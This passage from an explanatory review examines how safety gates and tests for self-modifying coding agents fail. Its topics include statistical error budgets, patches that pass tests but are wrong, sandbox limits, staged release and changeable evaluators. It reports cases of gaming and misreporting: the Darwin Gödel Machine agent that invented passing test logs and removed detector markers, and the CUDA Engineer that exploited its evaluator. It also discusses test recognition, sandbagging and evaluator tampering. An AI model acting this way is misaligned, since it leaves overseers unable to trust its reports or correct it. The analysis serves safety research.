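Scrivens proves that t<sub>n</sub> ≤ C × δ<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If β is 1/2 and the gate reduces its risk, δ<sub>n</sub>, in proportion to 1/n⁴, its rate of accepting safe changes, t<sub>n</sub>, falls at least as fast as 1/n². These rates have a finite sum, so the gate almost certainly stops accepting changes at some point. The theorem covers any risk that falls at least as fast as 1/n<sup>p</sup> with p above 1, if the two kinds of change overlap enough. It doesn't cover some schedules in which the risk falls more slowly but still has a finite sum.

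Another theorem gives a limit for a finite number of steps. In the bell-curve example, a gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million accepts only about 87 safe changes in a million. Scrivens contrasts this with a "verifier" that accepts 500,000 safe changes in a million and no unsafe ones. The verifier starts from a version known to be safe with a margin m. If a change of size 1 can alter the behaviour by at most L, every change smaller than m/L must be safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those.

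The theorems are mathematically sound, but they don't show that verification succeeds where classification fails. The verifier is also a rule that accepts or rejects a change based on one feature, its size. The limit doesn't apply to it because all small changes are safe, whereas the theorem assumes that no region contains only safe changes. The relevant difference between gates is therefore whether they have such a region to rely on.

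The figure of 87 also depends on the assumptions. It is based on a gate that would accept one unsafe change, on average, if all million changes were unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, a less strict gate can accept about 3,200 safe changes with the same expected number of mistakes. If safe and unsafe changes are three standard deviations apart instead of one, the limit rises from 87 to about 40,000.

Coding agents fall outside the theorem in two ways. The theorem concerns small adjustments to a program's numerical parameters, and Scrivens acknowledges that it may not apply to discrete changes such as code edits. It also assumes that the gate gets a fixed amount of information about each change, but a gate that runs the child can collect more by running it repeatedly. If one run separates safe from unsafe children by 0.1 standard deviations, the average of 2,500 runs separates them by five.

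The experiments in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), add little support. Scrivens made random changes to a controller with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 classifiers failed to meet the two conditions. But any classifier with a constant error rate fails by definition, because a constant risk per change adds up to infinity. One gate accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

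The verifier did not wrongly accept any changes, but it could accept only tiny ones. A typical change at the original size was about 21 times too large. When Scrivens made the changes 30 times smaller, the verifier accepted all 500. A search for improvements within the allowed region had raised performance by about 3% by the time it neared the edge. To go further, the search would have to repeat the computationally intensive safety check around the new version.

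### Gates with a budget for errors

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the original Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence. The developer sets a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help, such as 5%, and the gate divides this limit among its decisions. One way is to give attempt k the share

α<sub>k</sub> = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. For each attempt, the gate fixes the child and the test rules, then collects fresh results. It accepts the child only if a useless change would do at least as well with probability α<sub>k</sub> or less, where α<sub>k</sub> is that attempt's share. The total risk is then at most the sum of the shares, even if the attempts depend on one another. Failed attempts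 also use up their shares.

The gate can also use the kind of betting test that Rong He applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Here the gambler bets that the child is better, and the gate accepts the child once £1 has grown to £1/α<sub>k</sub>. The target is £40 for the first attempt and £2,200 for the tenth. Developers can check the total after every task and stop when they like. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checking makes a false acceptance more likely.

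Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem where they knew how good every setting was. They simulated 2,000 searches of 40 rounds each. A gate that relied on eight comparisons per change accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the searches. The budgeted gate never did, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the other gate, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons.

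Fresh evidence seems to have mattered more than the budget. A gate that retested each promising change at a fixed 5% level also made no errors and used slightly fewer resources. On a stricter version of the problem, even the eight-comparison gate made no errors. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of searches with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect, and the gate with the budget rejected so many useful changes that its final results were worse.

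The researchers also ran the gate twice while training an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second was the best of three options in development, where it scored 0.4 points better. That gain disappeared on fresh comparisons, with 401 wins and 405 losses, and the gate rejected the change.

Real gains for coding agents are often a few points, and confirming them takes many tasks. Suppose a child is truly five points better than its parent and the two differ on 22% of tasks, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. To have an 80% chance of accepting the child, the gate needs about 700 tasks at the first attempt, 1,500 at the tenth and 2,400 at the hundredth. SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Resampling those tasks can show that the child is better on them, but not that it is better on similar tasks outside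 the benchmark.

If the number of tasks can't grow, progress eventually stops. Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a finite error budget and a fixed limit on the strength of the evidence for each attempt will accept only a finite number of changes on average. Scrivens's result is similar, and in both cases collecting more evidence as the search goes on can avoid the limit.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built on this method for an agent that edits its own code, but left the gate for those edits out of the live tests because it was too slow. The rest of the system solved four more of 52 tasks with one model and five more with another. Each result comes from a single run, so luck could explain both. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantees still hold when an agent produces the data it learns from and the tests used to judge it.

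This kind of gate controls errors about the average score, but Wu and colleagues note that it does not limit rare, catastrophic losses. For example, a change might raise the success rate by five points but delete a user's files once in 10,000 runs. If the gate ran the child on 700 tasks, there would be a 93% chance that no deletion occurred during the test.

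## What a sandbox test cannot show

More test runs reduce random error but can't reveal a fault that never occurs under the test's conditions. A child version of the software is usually tested in a sandbox, where conditions differ from real use. These differences can hide faults even if the child does nothing to influence the test.

### Containing damage and predicting behaviour

A sandbox is meant to contain damage while a child runs and to provide evidence about how the child will behave outside. Successful containment is not evidence that the child is safe to release. Suppose a child deletes everything in `/work/`. In a sandbox it destroys only a copy, so the containment has worked. But developers learn of the deletion only if a test checks that folder afterwards. Otherwise the child passes and, once released, will delete a user's files too.

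A sandbox's two jobs, containing the software and showing how it behaves, can conflict. The most secure sandbox has no network connection, no real accounts and no customer data, but if a new version of the software can't send email, the test can't show whether it would email the wrong person. Developers can supply an imitation mail server, but the results are then reliable only to the extent that the imitation behaves like a real one.

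A passed test shows only that this version produced results the checks accepted, on these inputs, in this environment and within this time. The checks can accept a faulty result, because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does, and the expected result may itself be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording where each test came from, what supplied the expected answers and whether the repair system could use the test while writing the repair.

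### Repairs that pass every test and are wrong

Programs that repair other programs provided early evidence of how much a set of tests can miss. One of them, GenProg, made small changes, or patches, to a faulty program until it passed its tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that GenProg had correctly fixed only two bugs. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

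Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests properly, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. For most bugs, only one test failed before the repair. Deleting the code responsible made that test pass, and the other tests still passed unless one of them checked what the deleted code did. Some patches removed important safety checks or created new security vulnerabilities.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality, to see how much the rest of GenProg's method contributed. Kali produced passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. When they gave GenProg better tests and reran the searches that had produced wrong patches, it found no patches at all. The better tests kept GenProg from accepting wrong patches but didn't help it find correct ones.

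*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that incorrect patches passing the tests also outnumbered correct ones in newer repair systems. Letting a system try more kinds of patch could even reduce the number of correct repairs. A system that accepts the first passing patch is then more likely to find a wrong one before a correct one. A self-modifying agent runs the same risk if it keeps the first modified copy of itself that passes its tests.

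### Passing patches on SWE-bench

Language models write far better patches than GenProg did, but tests still accept some wrong ones. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three coding agents' patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original bug. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

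They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' own fix. In 29.6% of cases the two behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, so the researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are incorrect.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off. This stopped the false errors, but SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The patch resembles GenProg's deletions because it removed the symptom by skipping a necessary check.

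Stronger tests find errors that the existing tests miss. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

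The true error rate may be lower than 20%, because a new test can require something that the task didn't specify. One task concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new test used a number as the password, and 25 patches failed because they handled only text. Developers could disagree about whether those patches are wrong. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that were too closely tied to the original fix, but it is hard to catch them all.

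OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task never mentions. Others let incomplete solutions pass, a problem that an automated review found in 4.1% of the tasks and human reviewers found in 9.4%.

A patch can also work and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing the AI patches' approval rates by 68%. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected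 roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug, some broke other code and some were badly written. Human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But badly written code is a particular problem in a self-modifying agent, because the agent has to read and edit its own code to make its next change.

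These errors also affect which version a search chooses, because wrong patches inflate some agents' scores more than others. Under the strengthened tests, the top agent fell to fifth place and the second-place agent took the lead with 65.4%. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses among its versions by their SWE-bench scores, so it may choose a version whose patches pass the tests over one whose patches work.

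### How a time limit can hide a loss

Every practical test has a time limit. Let J(v) be the number of tasks on a fixed list that version v eventually solves, and J<sub>T</sub>(v) the number it solves within T steps. No gate can compute J for every version, because some versions run forever. But a gate can always compute J<sub>T</sub> by running the version for T steps on each task and counting the successes.

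Moser and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that a gate can be completely reliable about this limited score, J<sub>T</sub>. The gate considers a fixed number of proposals, with a fixed time limit for generating each. It runs each child for up to T steps and returns the first whose J<sub>T</sub> is higher than the parent's. This procedure always finishes, and any child it returns improves J<sub>T</sub>. If every proposal arrives in time and at least one improves J<sub>T</sub>, the gate will find such a child.

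The self-defeating child from Theorem 1 runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. It is not a problem here, because it runs out of time and scores 0. Running the whole gate takes more than T steps, since that includes running children for up to T steps each.

But a gate that is reliable about J<sub>T</sub> can still be wrong about J. Proposition 2 describes a series of changes that each raise J<sub>T</sub> and lower J. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

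| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score, J<sub>T</sub> | True score, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The original program solves every task, but too slowly to score. Each of three changes makes it fast at one task but unable to solve another. The gate accepts all three changes because the task each one breaks was already exceeding the time limit. The measured score rises from 0 to 3, even though the program can no longer solve half the tasks.

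How much this matters depends on why the limit exists. If users would also give up after T steps, slow solutions are worth nothing to them and J<sub>T</sub> is the better measure. The loss is real if developers stop each test after ten minutes to save money but users let the agent run overnight.

Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for routine decisions and retesting occasionally with a longer one. In the example, a long enough test would give scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3 and reveal the loss after the first change. They leave open how fast such losses could grow if the system that proposes changes adapts to the timing of the retests.

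### Differences between the sandbox and real use

A sandbox typically starts clean, runs one child and shuts down after the test. A released program may run for months, share a machine with other software and serve many people at once. Suppose a child leaves 10 MB of temporary files behind after every task. It passes a 60-task test, which produces only 600 MB, but it would fill a machine with 50 GB of free space after 5,000 tasks. Or suppose the child always saves its work in progress under the same file name. This is harmless in a test of one copy, but two copies on the same machine can overwrite each other's work.

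An automated check can also fail because it relies on a wrong description of the real environment. This happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for signs of an attack using rules that the company updates frequently. The definition of one type of rule listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches any value, so Falcon never looked for the missing one. The first rules of this type also used the wildcard, and they worked normally from March onwards.

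One of the new rules in the July update required a specific value in field 21. An automated validator approved the rule because the validator was also designed for 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

Falcon was not modifying itself, and a better sandbox test would have caught the fault, because running the new rule in a real copy of Falcon would have caused the same crash. CrowdStrike had stress-tested one example of this type of rule, and has since started testing every new rule. Earlier rules had run for months without trouble, but this was weak evidence that the July update was safe, because the update was the first to use a part of the program that they had not used. A self-modifying agent can easily make this kind of change, for example by starting to use an option that was always in its code.

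### Losses of safety that the score leaves out

A child agent can also get worse at something that its test doesn't measure. Most self-modifying agents are scored on how many tasks they complete, which doesn't show whether they still refuse harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let agents improve themselves in the usual ways and then tested their safety separately.

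In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote notes on the strategies it had used. With the same language model, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, a search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow on short programming problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the resulting workflow looks harmless. It generated three answers, then combined them or chose one. This last step tended to favour detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more harm. In one case, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

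A tool can also be safe in the task an agent made it for but unsafe in a later one. The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, the second of which involved a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks an archive, then use it on an archive built to overwrite files outside the chosen folder. Averaged across eight language models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The researchers designed the pairs to expose such faults, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But many of these tools would have passed a test on the first task.

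In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that records of entirely harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. They tested seven language models on three safety benchmarks, and the success rate of harmful requests rose in all 21 combinations. On a benchmark of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

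The researchers attribute most of the effect to the records' content, which shows how to complete tasks rather than when to refuse them. The extra length of the prompt was not the main cause, since GPT-4o's rate was 38% when they replaced the records with additional instructions of the same length. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

Changing the model itself can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that models from three families refused 96–99% of such requests before 500 steps of self-training and about 70–75% afterwards.

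Most of these experiments measure whether an agent goes along with harmful requests, not whether it causes harm on its own initiative. Many also used models from 2025. But *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of the decline when agents modified their own models, memories, tools and workflows. The survey describes it as an open question whether a self-modifying system can stay safe over many cycles without any human input.

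Some of these losses would be easy to detect. Given 60 harmful requests, an agent that refuses 99% will turn down about 59, and one that refuses 54% will turn down about 33, so a gate that included such a test would reveal the difference. It would not protect against losses that nobody had thought to test for, and detecting a loss doesn't repair it. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered only from 54.4% to 66.9%.

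A loss of safety can also appear after the test ends. In a customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A test before release could not have detected this, because the agent had not yet written the memory that caused it.

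### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can continue testing in real use while limiting the number of people at risk. After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike began releasing its rules in stages. A new rule goes first to a small group of computers, known as canaries, and then to progressively larger groups. At each stage the company waits, monitors data from the computers, and either continues or withdraws the rule. If the July update had gone to 1% of computers first, the other 99% would probably not have crashed, because the problem was immediate and obvious.

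Staged release also provides far more runs than most developers can carry out in a sandbox. Suppose a child deletes a user's files once in 10,000 runs, and 1,000 early users each run it ten times a day. The fault has a 63% chance of occurring on the first day and a 95% chance of occurring within three days. However, developers will discover it only after a user has lost files.

Monitoring helps only if it measures something the fault affects. Crashes are easy to count, but the loose-matching editor, which changed `timeout_ms` when asked to change `timeout_s`, would cause no crash or error message. To detect that kind of fault, developers could give the new version to a random half of the early users and compare how often people in each half undo the agent's edits.

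Waiting is also harder when a program changes quickly. If an agent makes ten acceptable changes a day and each needs a week of monitoring, 70 changes are being monitored at any time. The developers could release a week's changes together, but if something went wrong, they would have to find the cause among all 70, some of which might be harmful only in combination.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

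Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. This stops the faulty version from doing more harm but doesn't undo what it has already done. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the July update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Those that had crashed needed repairs, which people at first did by hand. It took ten days to bring about 99% of the affected type of installation back online.

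Some harms are permanent. No rollback can recall an email, make leaked data private again or recover a deleted file that has no backup. Developers can make some actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding large payments until the next morning. They cannot make a leak reversible, so they need to prevent the agent from sending the data.

A self-modifying agent also changes more than its code. In the experiment with the coding agent's notes, the notes caused the fall in refusals, so restoring an earlier version of the code but keeping the notes would leave such an agent just as unsafe. A full rollback must also restore the agent's memory, tools and instructions, and it discards anything useful the agent has learned since.

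Users' data can make even a full rollback difficult. Suppose a new version converts a database to a format that the old version can't read. If the developers restore the old program along with a copy of the old database, they lose everything that users have entered since the change. If they keep the new database, they first have to write and test a program that converts it back.

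## When the tested program can influence the test

A program can affect its own test by behaving differently while being tested or by changing the evidence the evaluator reads. It can do this without any intention to deceive.

### Digital organisms that stopped reproducing under test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria saw this happen in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) explains that the programs compete for the resources they need to reproduce, and that copying errors can make them reproduce faster or slower. Ofria wanted to study how the programs cope with frequent mutations, without the effect of faster reproduction. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

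Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the organisms' reproduction speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, while the inputs in the main population varied. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test's inputs but reproduced quickly everywhere else.

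Selection alone can produce this result. The test deletes a mutant that multiplies faster everywhere. A mutant that is no faster anywhere passes but gains no advantage. A mutant that is faster only outside the test passes and then outcompetes the rest. If one such mutant in a population of 1,000 multiplies 10% faster per generation than the others, its descendants make up half the population after about 73 generations.

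Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but reproduction speeds still rose, because organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time. An organism that used them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The problem ended when Ofria tracked speeds in the main population and removed any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

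A gate for coding agents also deletes children that show a fault during the test and keeps those that show it only elsewhere. The organisms did not need access to the gate, unlike the child in Theorem 1, which runs the gate and does the opposite. They needed many generations, whereas a typical search for a better coding agent makes fewer than 100 children. Blind selection has much less opportunity to produce children that hide a fault in such a short search, but a language model does not edit blindly, so it could produce them sooner.

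### Invented test results and missing markers

A program that reports on its own work can also supply false evidence. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes an agent that wrote a log of passing tests without running any. The log became part of the language model's input for its next step, so the model continued as if its change had passed.

According to *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to invent tool results when its record of earlier steps grew very long. In one example, it invented a log of six passing tests for a change to Django. The benchmark ran its own tests afterwards, so the log could not directly raise the agent's score. But the agent lost a chance to find its mistakes before submitting its work.

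The developers then ran a separate search, with 150 attempts, for a version that didn't invent tool results. They scored each version on three tasks, with a maximum average of 2. One version reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Another reached 2 after two modifications without solving the problem. The detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to its records of tool use, and the agent had removed them despite instructions to leave them alone.

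A search that returned the highest scorer would have chosen this version over the honest one. The archive stores every edit, so the developers could see that the markers had disappeared. Sakana AI describes this case as easy to detect, but someone still has to read the record. A perfect score after two edits is an obvious reason to look, while a two-point gain among hundreds of edits might not attract the same attention. The record must also be out of the agent's reach, as it is in Exo.

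Sakana AI had an earlier problem of this kind with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster routines for graphics chips. In February 2025 the company announced that many of the routines were 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside users soon found that one routine, listed as about 150 times faster, was about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some routines bypass the correctness check. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and promised to revise its paper.

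The AI CUDA Engineer did not modify itself, but a self-modifying agent would have built its next version on the false gain. A search for the highest score will find errors in the scoring if they are easier to reach than real improvements. An implausibly large gain is a good reason to check the evaluator first and repeat the measurement with separate code.

### If the model recognises a test or works below its ability

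The language model inside a coding agent might be able to tell a test from real use. It might still behave the same way in both, but good behaviour in the test would be weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. Even 30,000 harmless runs might show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test, and more runs of the same kind would not help.

Self-modification adds another way for a program to behave differently during a test than outside it. Even if the model behaves the same everywhere, an edit to the agent code could make the program's behaviour depend on some feature of the sandbox. Such a condition is easier to find than a difference inside the model, because people can read and search the agent code.

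A model might also work below its ability without saying so. Suppose developers ask an agent to add a stricter monitor to its own code, and every attempt fails. The gate correctly rejects the attempts, but the developers can't tell whether the change is too difficult or the model is underperforming. The agent's explanation won't resolve this if it omits the underperformance. The developers might learn more by giving the agent an equally difficult task with a different stated purpose. Much better work on that task would suggest that difficulty didn't cause the failures.

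### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

If a program can edit its evaluator, a higher score is no longer evidence that the program has improved. An agent that solves 30 of 60 test tasks could raise its score to 100% by deleting the 30 it fails. Most systems therefore prevent the program from editing its evaluator. In *HERA* (2026), for example, edits cannot change the scoring rules, the division of the data into separate sets or the limits on running the agent. *HarnessForge* (2026) describes a similar restriction, so that the same evaluator tests every new version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* also suggests giving a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

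*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes two ways for an agent to get a higher reward than its designers intended. In gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in what the reward measures. In tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Using an evaluator that can't be modified makes tampering harder but does nothing to prevent gaming. The loose-matching editor, for example, would still get its undeserved perfect score even if nobody could alter the test.

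Protecting the evaluator's code doesn't prevent all tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector was outside the agent's code, but it relied on markers inside that code, which the agent could remove. If the sandbox had recorded each tool call itself, removing the markers would have had no effect.

Developers can also hide the evaluator from the program being tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers report, without giving figures, that agents exploited the score more often when they could read the detection code. But hiding the code did not stop the agent that removed the markers, and the Avida organisms adapted to their test without ever having a description of it. A search that selects versions by their test results can adapt to the test even if nobody reveals how it works.

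Hidden material can also leak by accident. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that in the published code of both the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents, the agents could access answer keys, though this doesn't show that any agent used them.

### Letting a program change how it edits itself

If the evaluator is protected, a program can be allowed to change more of its other parts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure reads the results and proposes what to change. *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, makes this procedure editable too. Each version contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) explains that a change to the procedure takes effect the next time it runs.

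The developers compared this system with one whose meta agent never changed, running each five times. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. Median accuracy on held-out papers was 71% with an editable meta agent and 0% with a fixed one. A human-designed reviewer scored 63%. The starting agent also scored 0%, because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

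The improved meta agents also helped with a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 attempts each, they produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%, while the original meta agents stayed at 0%. When both kinds could keep changing themselves for 200 attempts, the improved agents reached 64% and the originals 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting with the improved agents may therefore have sped up early progress without improving the final result.

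One improvement was better record-keeping. Without being told to, the programs began to store earlier scores, explanations of what had gone wrong and plans for the next edit. In one note, a program recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, with 94% of papers accepted.

Such records can contain mistakes. One note lists 53% as the share of papers that version 64 accepted, while another summary lists it as the share rejected. Only a 53% acceptance rate fits the version's other results. This mistake may have done no harm, but later versions use these records to decide what to change, so one error can lead to many misguided edits.

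The evaluator, the task data and the language model stayed fixed, partly to prevent gaming. The rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments. In a smaller experiment, the system could rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. The average score on the two test tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the system's own rules and 0.53 with the human-designed rule. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to let the system control how parents are chosen. Progress levelled off within a few hundred attempts, and the developers suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be why.

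### Replacing the evaluator at checkpoints

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a fixed evaluator limits progress. In one search, agents wrote scientific papers and a language model reviewed them. When the reviewer stayed the same throughout, the search ended with an agent whose 75 scored papers all passed. But the reviewer agreed with only 78% of conference decisions on human-written papers. Once every paper passes, the score can't show whether a new agent writes better ones.

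Letting the evaluator change freely creates a different problem. A reviewer that becomes more lenient makes the writer appear to improve, even if the papers stay the same. In a blog post about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare a fixed test to a ceiling, and warn that a freely changing one has no floor. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first released in June 2026, changes the evaluator under strict conditions:

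1. Each version in the archive contains task agents, evaluators and a meta agent that can edit them all. The program that runs the search and keeps the scores stays fixed.
2. Between checkpoints, one frozen evaluator scores all the task agents that depend on it. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on *ground truth*, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At a checkpoint, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the ground truth.
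4. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It scores old versions again when it returns to them.

The search compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of accuracy, which the true figure should exceed with 95% probability. Suppose the current evaluator got 85 of 100 examples right and a rival got 9 of 10. The rival's raw accuracy is higher, but its cautious estimate is 64%, against 78% for the current evaluator, so it can't replace the current evaluator without more evidence. A replacement can still be less accurate than the evaluator it replaces, by up to four percentage points if the estimates can be wrong by two points in either direction.

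Erasing the old scores prevents the search from comparing agents that different evaluators have judged. When the researchers kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. But erasing scores means repeating evaluations, so the evaluator can be replaced only at checkpoints, which come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. In a search with 12,288 evaluations, this schedule requires at most 16,383 repeats, while replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 75 million.

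The table compares the best agents from this system with those from a similar search whose evaluators never changed. DeepSWE is a benchmark of long programming tasks. In the two coding searches, agents still had to pass ordinary tests, and the changing evaluator was an additional code reviewer.

| Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 held-out tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
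| Polyglot, 166 held-out tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted, average of four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Mathematical proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are weak evidence for changing the evaluator, because the differences were two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. The proofs covered only 20 problems, and one of the three graders came from the same search as the winning agent. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03, about the same as a human-designed system's 4.08.

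The difference in paper acceptance is too large to be chance, and it remains when the reviewer that the system produced is left out. The other three reviewers accepted an average of 44% of the system's papers and 26% of the baseline's. But they disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the winning agent's papers and another 86%. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts judged the papers or proofs, so the results show that AI reviewers preferred the papers, not that the research was better.

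The researchers also tried to correct a bias in favor of AI-written papers, which the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, they rewarded candidate successors for rejecting AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind, but its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

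The main limitation that Iacob and colleagues acknowledge is the ground truth. Successive evaluators can drift if it is poor or biased, and even a good ground truth, which keeps them accurate, ties them to what it already measures. The paper's guarantees also assume that nothing else changes between checkpoints, but a company that supplies a language model might update it.

In the paper-writing search, the ground truth consisted of human-written papers, but the evaluator was used to judge papers by AI agents. An evaluator that is accurate on human-written papers can still be easy to fool with papers by agents. Adding expert judgements of the agents' latest papers at each checkpoint would test for this directly, but experts would have to keep supplying them for as long as the search continued.
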